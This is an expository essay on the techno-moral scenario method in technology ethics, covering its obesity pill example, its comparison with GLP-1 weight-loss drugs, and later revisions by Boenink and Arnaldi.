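# Techno-moral scenarios: Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink's method and the obesity pill case

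## What a techno-moral scenario is for

A techno-moral scenario is a story about a possible future in which a technology and the morality around it both change. In the 2009 book chapter *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, three Dutch researchers, Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink, set out a method for writing such stories. Their example was an imaginary pill that lets people eat all they want without gaining weight. *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* presented a fuller framework in 2010.

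The method belongs to technology assessment, the attempt to work out how a technology will affect people and societies early enough to influence its design or regulation. Nobody can predict these effects with much confidence for new and emerging science and technology (NEST), so assessors often write scenarios instead. They sketch several alternative futures and discuss them with the people concerned, or look for policies that would work in most of them. Such scenarios already covered health, safety, the environment, working conditions, law and politics, but Swierstra and colleagues found that these lacked any systematic treatment of how new technologies regularly change people's moral views.

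The Dutch research project behind the method, 4TU.Ethics' *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, started from the position of policy makers, who always risk falling behind such changes. Cost-effectiveness analysis was too narrowly economic to help them and neglected questions of distribution. Medical technology assessment was broader, but it came only once a technology was already fairly well developed. Scenarios could come earlier, but the existing ones had faults. Most relied on technologists' judgement, so they covered moral and social questions haphazardly and with little argument. They also described oddly peaceful futures in which nobody disagreed. The project's researchers thought the most basic fault was that scenario writers treated moral beliefs as fixed, as if people would judge a new technology the same way after living with it for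 decades.

The project proposed to examine the ethical dimensions of each case, how robust the norms involved were, how those norms had been developing, and which patterns recur in people's reactions to new technologies. Its hypothesis was that this would allow researchers to "plausibly predict future moral controversies", given a rough idea of what would be technically feasible. In the 2009 chapter, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink describe a more modest aim, which they call "controlled speculation", a phrase from the technology researcher Arie Rip. They consider the future impossible to predict, partly because it depends on choices people have yet to make.

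### Morality, ethics and the contraceptive pill

Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink need an account of morality before they can say how a technology could change it, and they take theirs from the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. In Dewey's view, people are primarily active beings who start to reflect when their habits stop working. Moral norms began as conscious answers to practical problems, such as a conflict of interests or how to live, and then became routine. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example that most people never decide not to kill an irritating colleague, because the idea doesn't occur to them. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink call these unreflective routines morality, or "cold" ethics. They use the term ethics, or "hot" morality, for what people do when a routine fails and they start to argue about it, because someone has openly broken it, it clashes with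 another routine, or it gives no satisfactory answer to a new problem. In debates about technology, health and safety are usually cold values, while the medical use of embryonic stem cells is a hot subject.

One consequence is that people know their own morality rather badly. In a later paper on the normative challenges of technology, Swierstra (2015) describes asking students to write down the norms they are following in class. They list punctuality, respectful listening and switched-off phones, which are the norms they and their classmates keep breaking, and overlook the rest. A scenario writer therefore cannot simply list current norms and ask how a technology would affect them, since people notice many norms only by contrast with another way of doing things. By describing a different practice, a scenario can help people see what they value in their current one, a use that has little to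 do with forecasting.

New technologies are among the things that unsettle moral routines. When this happens, people try to restore the fit between the technology and their norms by changing one or both, so technology and morality co-evolve. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink's main example is the contraceptive pill. The pill made it easier for women in Western countries to claim sexual autonomy, and harder for others to argue against them, because autonomy was already a recognised value there. In a patriarchal society, Swierstra and colleagues point out, the pill could have deepened women's subjection by making their bodies permanently available.

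In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013), Swierstra describes how the contraceptive pill affected Dutch morality. Before the pill, the dominant morality confined sex to marriage and reproduction, subjected women to closer scrutiny than men, and held that marital rape was logically impossible. The threat of unwanted pregnancy, and of the disgrace it brought unmarried women, helped enforce this morality, and the pill removed that threat. Most general practitioners had discouraged contraceptives because unreliable ones led to unwanted pregnancies and so to illegal abortions. Once a reliable one existed, the same wish to prevent abortions gave them reason to prescribe it.

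Even so, Swierstra notes that more than forty years later many Dutch citizens still lived by the rules of the 1950s, and that others had ignored those rules long before the pill arrived. These norms were all present beforehand, and what changed was their relative strength. The case is good evidence against the idea that a technology determines the moral outcome by itself. It is weaker evidence of how much the pill contributed, because the same decades brought the second wave of feminism and Swierstra does not try to separate their effects. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), who also study the pill as a historical case, object that accounts of this kind leave out moral uncertainty. They argue that a technology is disruptive partly because people no longer know what is right and have to find out.

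### Moral consequences and soft impacts

A scenario writer has to distinguish morally relevant consequences from moral consequences, which are easily confused. Morally relevant consequences are effects that people judge by standards they already hold. If a reliable contraceptive prevents abortions, a doctor of 1960 who thinks abortion wrong can count that in its favour without revising any belief. Moral consequences are effects on the standards themselves, such as the decline of the view that a woman who has sex before marriage has done something shameful. Swierstra and colleagues treat the study of moral consequences as a descriptive task, separate from judging whether a change in standards would be welcome.

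A related distinction, between hard and soft impacts, concerns what institutions will take seriously. According to Swierstra, an impact is hard if people can quantify it, nobody disputes that it is a harm, and the technology causes it directly. Damage to users' health from a drug is an example. Soft impacts fail at least one of these tests and concern roles, norms, values and identities. Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, in *Beyond checklists* (2015), give an example from telecare, in which nurses at a remote centre monitor patients through communication technology. Some physicians did not object to what the equipment did, but refused to use it because they felt the centre took over part of their responsibility, and with it part of their professional autonomy.

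The distinction between hard and soft impacts is a matter of degree, and it changes over time. People once saw doing something "unnatural" as a plain harm and hardly noticed whether a technology was sustainable. Today, roughly the opposite is true among engineers and policy makers. Swierstra also regards the distinction as largely rhetorical, a way for policy makers and technology companies to limit the effects they accept responsibility for. In *Risk and soft impacts* (2012), he and Hedwig te Molder similarly complain that risks are treated as objective and factual, and everything else as emotional and partisan, so that officials can set it aside.

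The difference between hard and soft impacts helps explain why the method uses stories. Assessors can estimate a hard impact by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of the harm. A soft impact is usually a gradual change rather than an event. It alters how people nurse, raise children or manage themselves, and it depends on how they respond to the technology. A story can show different people responding differently and let readers see the new practice from a participant's point of view, but it can't measure how likely any of this is.

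### Three reasons for looking ahead

Swierstra and colleagues give three reasons for exploring moral change in advance. The most practical is that new technologies provoke strong feelings, and policy makers do better if they anticipate them. European distrust of Monsanto's genetically modified crops, for example, took policy makers by surprise. Swierstra and colleagues want policy makers to create conditions and procedures in which such disputes can unfold productively, but do not suggest that a warning would have let officials prevent this one. Their aim differs somewhat from that of the research project, which was also meant to help policy makers prevent technologies that society would find morally unacceptable.

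Techno-moral scenarios are also meant to improve the quality of the judgement itself. By the time a technology is in general use, it will have changed the society around it, including some of the norms by which people now judge it, so people who debate it in isolation are debating something that will never exist. The rest of the chapter relies most on this reason. If Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink are right that technology and morality co-evolve, an assessment that holds morality constant describes the wrong thing, however carefully it counts costs and benefits.

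The last reason is educational. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink argue that modern life offers no solid moral foundations, citing the line from the *Communist Manifesto* that "all that is solid melts into air". They say scenarios give citizens practice in accepting this and learning to deal with it. The chapter provides no evidence that reading scenarios has this effect. Not everyone would agree, either, that citizens should be trained to accept moral change rather than to notice it and sometimes resist it.

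### Whose standards should judge an imagined future?

Readers who are convinced by a scenario that a technology may well change a moral norm still have to decide whether that change would be good, and it is not obvious which norms they should use to judge it. For example, Swierstra observes that the pessimists of the 1950s were right that the contraceptive pill would let women break away from the sexual morality of the time. They called this decay, but most people in the same countries now call it emancipation.

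Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink reject the two simplest ways of choosing between today's morality and an imagined future one. Moral presentism favours today's morality, and so excludes the possibility that later generations will have learned something worth knowing now. Moral futurism favours the later morality, and excludes the possibility that people now see something their successors will have lost sight of. Swierstra and his colleagues regard both as forms of relativism. The traditional alternative is to appeal to eternal and universal standards, but they reject this "transcendentalism" too, because it does not fit their view of norms as answers to practical problems and because they think it makes people less curious and less willing to learn.

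They nevertheless believe that present judgement has a particular advantage. While a technology is new, its design and the norms around it can still change easily. This becomes harder as the technology spreads, because people build their lives and businesses around it, acquire interests in it and claim rights to it, and the new norms become routine. People living in that future would find it hard to ask whether the new rights and duties were desirable, and harder still to undo them. Those who imagine it beforehand still have alternatives and no stake yet in the outcome.

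Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink compare the method to John Rawls's original position, the thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. They argue that distance from a future society makes deliberation more open and rational in both cases, because the people deliberating do not yet identify with that society's biases. The comparison is limited, because Rawls's deliberators don't know their own wealth, talents or convictions, while readers of a scenario do. A drug company's director and a patient will each bring their present interests to a scenario about the same medicine. The distance keeps readers from being biased by attachment to the new arrangement, but it does not reduce their attachment to the old one.

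Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink anticipate the objection that present deliberation is as much a product of present technologies as future deliberation will be of future ones, and they concede it. Kiran and colleagues add support for the criticism: if technologies help to shape moral frameworks, they also influence the criteria that assessors apply to them. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink accept that people cannot jump over their own "moral shadows", but hold that it is still worth trying. Imagining a different morality broadens the mind much as travel does. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, they argue that moral learning does not require a neutral standpoint; people need only seek out conflicting perspectives that make them question their prejudices. A reader of the obesity pill story, for instance, has to ask what self-control by willpower is worth if a medicine can have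 the same effect.

This partly answers the objection, though less fully than the chapter's language suggests. It replaces the claim that the present occupies a better position overall with a more modest one, that people judge better after comparing two moralities than after considering one. That seems right, and it survives the objection, since a conditioned judge can still improve. But real travellers meet people who contradict them, whereas the strangers in a scenario say only what its writers could think of. The comparison also does not tell readers which morality to prefer. The closest the chapter comes to a standard is a list of "core values" (openness, curiosity, reflexivity, creativity and willingness to learn), which Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink defend on the ground that they reflect the dynamism of a technological culture. So the values meant to guide people in judging technological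 change come from the culture that produces it, which was the critic's complaint. Swierstra and his colleagues could reply that nobody can revise a moral view without some openness and willingness to learn. This is a fair defence of those two values as conditions of inquiry, but it gives no reason to welcome one particular change over another.

In Swierstra's history of organ transplantation, the older definitions of death meant that surgeons could not take vital organs from a body fresh enough for the transplant to succeed without, in effect, killing the donor. The new concept of "brain death" resolved the conflict. Swierstra presents this as a moral innovation and as part of what he calls techno-moral learning, in which people consider changes to the technology and changes to the morality on equal terms. A sceptic could describe the same events as a profession redefining death because it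 needed organs. Deciding between these descriptions requires judging whether the new definition is a good one, and a willingness to consider every solution does not settle that.

An imagined future also lacks the experience people will have in the real one. Kudina and Verbeek, in *Ethics from Within* (2019), studied online discussions of Google Glass, a computer worn like a pair of spectacles, to see how people who had encountered the technology were working out new meanings of privacy. They offer this as a modest, empirically informed kind of anticipation, though it comes later than a scenario can, when there is less left to change. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, draws on Wittgenstein to raise a more radical doubt about whether social disruption is predictable and whether people's ethical responses to it are justified.

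In his 2015 paper Swierstra repeats the case against presentism, futurism and eternal standards, but drops the comparison with Rawls. He now objects to ethics modelled on law, in which the only question about a technology is whether to prohibit or allow it. He compares living with technology to raising an adolescent or getting along with neighbours, where people keep negotiating and revising, and calls this "coping". This view suits a method that produces better questions more reliably than it produces verdicts. It is less useful to a funding body or a regulator, which eventually has to say yes or no.

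## Building the obesity pill scenario and comparing it with real drugs

In the 2009 chapter, Swierstra and colleagues imagine the obesity pill as a product of genetic research. They are interested in how people would argue about the pill, so they do not explain how it works. They tell the story in four stages: the moral routines before the pill (status quo), its introduction (novelty), the dispute that follows (conflict) and the settling of that dispute (closure). Their 2010 framework has three steps instead.

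### Status quo: willpower or environment

The writer starts by describing how people already judge obesity. In the Netherlands, Swierstra and colleagues found two competing discourses, or established ways of talking about obesity and assigning responsibility for it.

In the discourse of individual responsibility, obesity is a sign of a weak will and a taste for the wrong things in life. Each person has a duty to keep a healthy weight, and others have no duty to help. Justice comes up mainly when people object to paying for the illnesses of the weak-willed. The other discourse, popular among policy makers and scientists, avoids moralising. Its supporters argue that the state should protect people from obesity by changing the social, economic and physical environment to make healthy living easier. They see this as a matter of justice as well as of results.

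In the existing debate, supporters of environmental policies argued that surroundings largely determine how people live, or that the right to a healthy life outweighs free choice. Defenders of willpower answered that some people will behave badly in any surroundings, that freedom matters more than physical health, and that "undeserved" leanness is not a worthy goal. A scenario writer can use this last argument to guess how defenders of willpower would respond to a slimming pill.

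In *Obesity in 2020* (2011), Swierstra and Keulartz identified a third discourse, which locates the cause of obesity in the body and gives physicians responsibility for it. The 2009 story leaves this discourse out, which makes it simpler. But if some people already saw obesity as a medical condition, the story overstates how much the pill contributed to that view.

### Novelty and conflict: how NEST-ethics prompts the writer

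The writer uses NEST-ethics to imagine the dispute. NEST-ethics is an inventory of recurring arguments about new technologies that Swierstra and Arie Rip compiled in 2007. Swierstra and colleagues assume that people will argue about future technologies much as they have argued about earlier ones. They give each argument a code number, so that the writer can go down the list and ask who would make each one about the new technology, and in what words.

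The list begins with arguments about consequences. Promoters promise a benefit, and sceptics can ask whether the promise is credible, whether side effects will outweigh the benefit, whether there is a better way to get it, and whether it is a benefit at all. Arguments about rights and principles come next. Promoters may claim that people are entitled to the technology, or only that nobody may stop them from buying it. Opponents can reject the principle (which is rare), deny that it applies, use it to support the opposite conclusion, or argue that another principle matters more. In arguments about justice, people disagree over whether to distribute benefits by equality, merit, need or chance, and whether the benefits will reach the poor without political help.

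Arguments about the good life mostly concern how far people should try to control their fate. Promoters say that humanity has always pushed past its limits. Critics warn against playing God or defying nature, and say that life loses its meaning when nothing resists our wishes. They also object to technical solutions for social problems, and fear that people will release forces they cannot control. The last group of arguments concerns technology and moral change in general: whether anyone can steer technology, whether it solves more problems than it causes, and whether people will get used to a new device or slide towards moral decay.

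The scenario begins with the pill's promoters, who say it will cure obesity and save society the cost, that nobody has grounds to deny it to others, that falling prices will close the gap in obesity between rich and poor, and that it frees people from the whims of their bodies. These arguments make the pill look like a neutral means to a goal everyone shares. Swierstra and colleagues disagree, because the older discourses each tie a healthy weight to a particular means, one to a strong will and the other to a healthy environment, and the pill offers a healthy weight without either.

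The objections follow from what each camp already values. The chapter leaves out the code numbers at this point to keep the story readable, but it is easy to match most of the objections to the list:

| Challenge from the list | Defenders of willpower | Supporters of environmental policies |
|---|---|---|
| Will the promise come true? | Probably, for many people | Poorer people, who suffer most from obesity, can't afford the pill or lack the discipline to take it |
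| What are the side effects? | Empty hedonism and weaker characters | Less effort to improve people's surroundings, so inequality lasts longer |
| Is the result really good? | Leanness was honourable as a sign of self-control, and loses its value when people can buy it | Health that depends on permanent medication is a form of disease |
| Does autonomy support the pill? | No, because it replaces dependence on the body with dependence on medicine | No, because people first have a right to surroundings that help them choose freely |
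| Is this the right kind of control? | No, people should earn a healthy body | No, it is a technical answer to a social problem |

Defenders of willpower have trouble denying people the right to buy the pill, because they support free choice. Some hardliners on the other side would ban it until everyone lives in a healthy environment.

The promoters answer each camp separately. They tell the defenders of willpower that autonomy means letting consumers decide for themselves. They add that Greek, Roman and Christian moralists praised mental self-control only because no better method was available. They agree with the policy makers that results are what count, and suggest letting the wealthy volunteer as test subjects. If the pill works, they argue, paternalistic policies lose their justification, and justice requires making the pill available to everyone.

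The list works here as Swierstra and colleagues intend, by leading the writer to two sets of opponents who dislike the pill for different reasons. A less systematic writer might have imagined a single group of critics. Other writers would fill in the list differently, which Swierstra and colleagues consider an advantage because they want to stimulate the imagination, not establish truths. But because the list comes from past debates, it is unlikely to suggest a new kind of argument.

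### Closure: two guides to plausibility

The story still needs an ending, and Swierstra and colleagues admit that they are on "very thin ice" in writing one. A full study would include one scenario in which the technology changes, one in which morals change, and one in which both change. The ending does not have to be likely. Scenario writers often describe improbable events, such as a nuclear reactor exploding, because the consequences would be so serious. But the ending must be plausible enough for readers to suspend their disbelief, and Swierstra and colleagues offer two guides for achieving this.

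One guide is robustness, meaning how well a norm or value resists change. Swierstra and colleagues judge it by how often a norm has proved useful in new settings. Autonomy, for example, began as an idea about the political status of fifteenth-century Italian city-states within the Holy Roman Empire. It later played a part in religious disputes, in the philosophy of Rousseau and Kant, and finally in medical ethics. Swierstra and colleagues place such principles at the macro level, where change is slowest. The meso level contains versions adapted to a particular practice, such as the rule that patients must give informed consent. The micro level contains concrete questions, such as whether doctors should ask ten-year-olds for their consent, and the answers to these change most easily. Swierstra and colleagues compare the levels to the view from a fast train, where the foreground rushes past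 and the horizon hardly moves.

This rule of thumb is reasonable, but it has large exceptions. Swierstra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that beliefs about the perversity of homosexuality and the natural hierarchy between men and women also had a long history, yet changed within a few decades, partly because of the contraceptive pill. A scenario writer in 1950 who judged beliefs by how long they had lasted would have expected both to survive. Even when a principle is robust, the writer can't infer which position people will use it to support. In the dispute over the obesity pill, all sides appeal to autonomy but mean different things by it.

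The other guide is the maxim "ought implies can", which Swierstra and colleagues credit to David Hume, though philosophers usually credit it to Immanuel Kant. They treat "can" as a matter of degree. If a norm is very hard to follow, most people will dismiss it as utopian or fit only for moral heroes. A technology that makes the norm easier to follow will therefore increase support for it, and may give people duties they did not have before. Technology can also weaken a norm by making what it requires harder to do. Swierstra and colleagues compare norms to genes, which may be active or inactive depending on their surroundings.

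### The liberation of fun

In the ending that Swierstra and colleagues sketch, doctors first prescribe the pill to a small group of pathologically obese patients for whom nothing else has worked. Hardly anyone can object, because withholding an available medicine from these patients would harm them.

Disputes then begin over who else should get the pill. Medicine has no sharp line between a disease and a bad habit, and obese people have reason to seek a diagnosis because others look down on them. Some press their doctors for a prescription, arguing that their condition is essentially the same as that of patients who already get the pill. Meanwhile, the pill is easy to buy online, and healthy people start to use it as a lifestyle drug. They say that they harm nobody and are free to do as they like.

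In the scenario, once a pill can treat obesity, people see it as a disease rather than a sin, and appeals to willpower lose influence. Many come to see exercise as a waste of time. Enthusiasts welcome hedonism because having fun no longer leads to illness, and they see no reason for guilt because users pay for the pill themselves. Support for environmental policies also weakens, as people ask why the state should make them climb stairs when they can take a pill. Swierstra and colleagues call this moral change "the liberation of fun". People still value benevolence, justice, autonomy and the avoidance of harm, but they now interpret these principles in ways that favour the pill.

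The victory is incomplete, because some opponents begin to prize a "natural" weight and others insist that obesity is a symptom of economic injustice. Swierstra and colleagues present the story as a "proof of principle" for their method and say that other endings are just as imaginable.

### The 2011 obesity scenarios

Swierstra and Keulartz later wrote a fuller set of scenarios, all set in 2020, that did not fit in the 2009 chapter. The scenarios share certain trends, such as an ageing population, but differ in a driver, a development that could go either way. Here the driver is whether genetic research leads only to better prevention or also to a pill. To make the scenarios comparable, they asked the same questions of each: what becomes possible, which rights and duties appear, who is responsible, who bears the costs, and how ideas of the good life change. A supporter of the winning discourse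 narrates each scenario, usually with some contempt for the losers.

In "Health as merit", people can get diet and exercise advice suited to their genes, and those who ignore it lose their claim on other people's help. The narrator says, "The possibility of prevention turned into an obligation." In "Corporate responsibility", obese customers sue fast-food chains, chocolate bars carry health warnings, and the state screens children's genes. In the third scenario, which retells the liberation of fun, obesity also becomes a mark of low income.

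The first two scenarios are the most useful addition. Neither contains a cure, and both involve much the same genetic knowledge, yet people blame the individual in one and companies in the other. The difference comes from politics. In one country the government has privatised much of health care, while in the other voters have turned against privatisation. These scenarios are a better illustration than the single ending from 2009 of the claim that technology does not determine moral change by itself.

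### Comparison with GLP-1 drugs

The two guides to plausibility rest on claims about how morals change, and real drugs now make it possible to check those claims. Neither set of scenarios was meant as a prediction, so the method has not failed if events turned out differently.

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), imitate a hormone that helps regulate blood sugar and appetite. Companies developed them for diabetes, and US regulators approved semaglutide for obesity in 2021. The drugs make people less hungry, so users eat less, whereas the imaginary pill lets people eat without limit. They therefore cannot show whether people would embrace hedonism if overeating had no consequences. A fair comparison can cover how a medicine spreads beyond its first patients, who gets it, and what people think of weight loss that seems to take less willpower.

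Use of the real drugs seems to be spreading much as it does in the scenario. *GLP-1 Drug Use Triples In Two Years As American Obesity Rate Falls* (Scott, 2026) reports Gallup surveys in which 3% of US adults were taking the drugs for weight loss in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. Gallup's own report, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026), puts the share who have ever tried them at 15%. In Britain, *Survey warns of ‘lifestyle drive’ for weight-loss medication* (Bone, 2026) describes a survey suggesting that short-term aesthetic goals may be driving interest in the drugs, though an online pharmacy commissioned it.

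Access has been more complicated than in the 2009 story, where a diagnosis gets people the pill. In July 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began a trial that offers the drugs for weight loss at $50 a month until the end of 2027. According to ABC News' *Medicare is now covering some GLP-1 weight loss drugs for $50* (2026), patients need a body mass index of at least 35, or at least 27 with another health condition. But a diagnosis of diabetes, sleep apnoea or fatty liver disease disqualifies them from the discount, and they have to seek cover through their ordinary drug plans. Millman (2026), in *Medicare Plans Rarely Cover Anti-Obesity Drugs for Other FDA-Approved Purposes*, reports that these plans rarely pay for anti-obesity drugs for other medical reasons.

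In YouGov's *Weight Loss Drugs* (2026), an August survey of 1,103 US adults, 64% said private insurance should cover prescription weight-loss drugs and 56% said the same of Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. This support fits the idea that obesity is a disease better than it fits the story's cheerful consumers, who feel no guilt because they pay for the pill themselves.

### Do people still admire willpower?

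In the story, moral judgement of obesity fades quickly once a medicine exists. Bachmakova, Buyukbabani and colleagues (2025), in *Even with diet and exercise, Ozempic use reduces perceived effort and praiseworthiness*, provide some of the best evidence on whether this is happening. They ran two experiments in which US adults read about Susan or Jim, who had always been overweight and had lost 50 pounds in a year. Depending on the group, the character had dieted and exercised, used Ozempic, or done both. The first experiment, in May 2024, had 306 participants after exclusions, and the second, a preregistered replication in January 2025, had 679. These are the average ratings from the second, on scales from 0 to 100:

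| Method of weight loss | Effort | Praiseworthiness | Change in values | Change as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise | 71.3 | 88.9 | 48.6 | 57.3 |
| Ozempic with diet and exercise | 61.9 | 83.4 | 43.9 | 53.3 |
| Ozempic alone | 43.2 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 50.7 |

The article's text swaps the two lower praise scores, but its pairwise comparisons confirm the order given here. Participants gave less credit to a character who used Ozempic even when that character also exercised and ate well. The differences in effort and praise were large and appeared in both experiments, while the differences in how much the character seemed to have changed as a person were small.

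This resembles the objection that leanness loses its value when people can buy it, but it is milder, since a score of 72 out of 100 is still praise. Bachmakova and colleagues also point out that participants may have reasonably thought that dieting is easier with less appetite. In that case, they still admired effort but were not reacting against the drug itself.

A newer study, *An experimental investigation of the stigmatization of weight loss and regain* (Standen, Phelan and Tomiyama, 2026), found harsher judgements. It asked 607 US adults about a person who had lost 35 pounds with a GLP-1 drug, had lost it through diet and exercise, or had obesity with no weight loss mentioned. On a seven-point scale of willingness to spend time with the person, the dieter averaged 5.51, the person who had lost no weight 5.25 and the drug user 4.99. The researchers had expected the person who had lost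 no weight to be rated lowest. Participants also credited the drug user with fewer good qualities than the person who had lost no weight, though the two did not differ significantly on bad ones. In a second experiment, 706 participants judged someone who regained weight after stopping the drug about as harshly as someone who regained it after stopping a diet.

The gaps are small, and both studies asked Americans about fictional people at a single point in time. The studies show that moral judgement of weight loss persists now that an effective drug exists, but not whether it is weaker than it was ten years ago. Public opinion of the drugs is divided. In the YouGov survey, 28% called them good for society, 22% bad and 30% neither, and the rest were unsure.

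### Disease, blame and new duties

The shift from seeing obesity as a sin to seeing it as a disease has real advocates. In Pharmacy Times' *Reframing Obesity* (2026), the physician Robert Kushner compares obesity to diabetes and tells patients that it is biology and not their fault. The drug company Eli Lilly has run a British campaign called "Obesity Is a Disease". In the 2009 story, obese people themselves do most to bring about this shift, whereas in reality a company with a product to sell is helping to pay for it.

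Critics of the campaign argue much like the supporters of environmental policies in the story. *Being wary of drug company campaigns to de-stigmatize obesity* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes a BMJ opinion article which accepts that the drugs benefit eligible patients, but warns that responsibility and resources "may drift away" from causes such as deprivation, marketing and the food environment. *Caught in a loop* (Riediger, 2026) analysed the websites of GLP-1 manufacturers and the non-profits they sponsor, and found that the sites acknowledge social causes but treat them within a medical framework. These findings are evidence of how companies present obesity, but provide little evidence of whether governments have cut back on prevention.

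Calling obesity a disease may not end the blame either. *Beyond the prescription* argues that the drugs are unlikely to reduce stigma much, since people in the places it studies keep describing their use as "cheating". It also reports that patients in Japan must show they have tried six weeks of dieting and exercise before they qualify for a prescription. "Health as merit" has a similar rule, under which people must follow a strict regime before they can claim help as incurably obese.

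Two of Bachmakova's co-authors, Nanette Ryan and Julian Savulescu, have suggested elsewhere that widely available drugs could make matters worse for people who stay overweight, because others will think they no longer have an excuse. This reasoning applies the principle that "ought implies can" to body weight itself. In 2009 Swierstra and colleagues used the same principle to explain why people would stop demanding self-control once there was an easier way to be thin. The principle supports the opposite ending equally well, because people may feel more entitled to demand thinness as it becomes easier to achieve.

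## The bionanotechnology scenario, later revisions and criticisms

The obesity pill mainly unsettled informal opinions about willpower and blame. In 2010, Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding applied their method to medical experiments on humans, which have formal rules, and set it out as a procedure that other researchers could follow. Brey's *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012) and Arnaldi's *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* both describe the method.

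### Three steps, then repeat

The builder begins by "sketching the moral landscape", which means describing the technology and the current beliefs, practices and regulations that bear on it, sometimes with a history of how they developed. The 2009 story similarly opened with two discourses about obesity. The 2010 framework adds the idea of a moral regime, meaning the institutional practices, rules and procedures that put abstract principles into effect. A moral regime gives people tasks and duties, and rewards or punishes them. The builder also looks at how people settled earlier disputes about similar technologies. For example, Arnaldi suggests that a scenario about performance-enhancing drugs at work could draw on the history of doping in sport.

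Next, the builder generates possible controversies using NEST-ethics, the inventory of recurring arguments. The builder collects the promises people make for the technology, then the likely objections, then the replies to them. According to Brey, the material can come from literature reviews and from workshops with policy makers and experts in technology assessment. The builder may also ask how the dispute would affect the technology's development. The 2009 story did not do this, and its pill stays the same throughout.

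The last step is to construct closure by judging which resolution of the dispute is most plausible. The builder can then repeat the second and third steps to reach further into the future, because each closure creates new rules and habits that the next development can disturb. In a related chapter on synthetic biology, Boenink adds that a builder can write two or more closures for one controversy, so that the scenario branches.

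Repetition is the main gain over the obesity story, which had only one round, because it lets a scenario show how the settlement of one dispute shapes the next. It also makes the later parts of the story much less certain. If a scenario writer had an even chance of correctly predicting how each of three successive disputes would be settled, the chance of getting all three right would be one in eight.

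### Why not use ethical technology assessment?

Boenink and her colleagues compare their framework with ethical technology assessment, which Palm and Hansson proposed in 2006 to give early warning of ethical problems. Assessors stay in close contact with a technology's developers and check its expected features and effects against a list of nine issues, including privacy, sustainability, gender, minorities and justice. They repeat this throughout development and report to designers and policy makers.

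Boenink and her colleagues object that ethical technology assessment looks only a short way ahead. Morality usually changes over the long term, so an assessor who takes small steps may not see the change coming. Arnaldi adds that the method recognises technology's influence on morality but treats that influence as a side issue.

A defender could answer that frequent reassessment is safer than a twenty-year story, since assessors can revise the checklist as people's values change. But small revisions could also hide how much those values have changed, because each step may look acceptable even though people at the start would have rejected the end result. A scenario lets people compare the start and the end directly. It seems better suited to asking where a series of design decisions is leading, while the checklist gives designers something to act on now.

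### Experiments on humans, 2010 to 2030

The example in the 2010 paper concerns biomedical nanotechnology (the medical use of materials and devices built at molecular scale) and the moral regime of experimenting with human beings. Brey reports that the scenario is set in Dutch society between 2010 and 2030 and projects several changes in the moral practices around medical experiments. Neither Brey nor Arnaldi describes the individual disputes or how they end.

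The method is easier to check here than in the obesity pill case because rules about medical research are written down. A scenario builder can therefore say which rule a new technology would strain and who would have to change it. A reader in 2030 can compare the scenario with the rules then in force, whereas a change in how people feel about self-control is much harder to establish.

Boenink and her colleagues credit their framework with widening social and political deliberation. They impose its main limit themselves by seeking plausible developments "without succumbing to predictive claims".

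In 2010, Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink published another scenario study, *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, on screening the population for genetic susceptibility to common diseases.

### Arnaldi's workshops and four paradigms of responsibility

In most of this work, researchers write the scenarios and then show them to stakeholders or the public. In 2018 Arnaldi proposed that members of the public should help write them. The proposal came out of the debate on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's performance, where supporters and critics had reached a stalemate. Arnaldi also thought that earlier scenarios had left one matter largely implicit, namely who is responsible for the effects of a new technology. The revised method therefore asks participants to work through four paradigms of responsibility, which Arnaldi takes from the work of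 Gorgoni:

| Paradigm | What gives rise to responsibility | Main response | Who carries it | Direction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Wrongdoing | Sanctions | Individuals | Backward |
| Risk | Damage, whoever caused it | Compensation, for example through insurance | The system as a whole | Both |
| Safety | Uncertainty about possible harm | Precaution | Society collectively | Forward |
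| Responsible innovation | Society's needs and values | Participation | Developers and others together | Forward |

Participants first invent a character. Arnaldi's example is Frans, a 45-year-old Dutch financial analyst with a family and a mortgage, whose boss tells him to get a brain implant or lose his job to a computer. Participants then describe the technology, the moral views about it and the social setting, including whether people mainly compete or cooperate. To help people who know little about the subject, Arnaldi divides promises into those that offer protection from a threat and those that offer a benefit.

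Frans hears that the implant will raise his productivity and his salary. He worries that he can never switch it off, that he can only afford a cheap one while the company pays for the managers' chips, and that work would lose its satisfaction if it took no effort. His professional association petitions the European Commission and Parliament.

The participants next write a rough scenario for each paradigm. Under fault, producers pay fines for unsafe implants, and users sue both the producers and the employers who overwork them. Under risk, insurance pays for malfunctions, and Frans thinks employers should provide regular neurological examinations. Finally, participants check which elements are compatible and combine them into one or more "meta-scenarios". Compensation and sanctions can coexist, for instance, but a scheme based on voluntary compliance may clash with one based on punishment.

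This is an improvement for anyone designing rules, because it replaces a vague ending with questions about who pays, who can sue and who has to act first. It is less useful for studying moral change. In all three endings that Arnaldi prints, Frans gives in and takes the chip because he needs the job. The endings differ in who is liable, but none returns to his doubt about effortless work or shows whether people still value effort. The example is only a mock scenario, based on work by students in Padua who tried out the method in 2017, so fuller workshops might do better.

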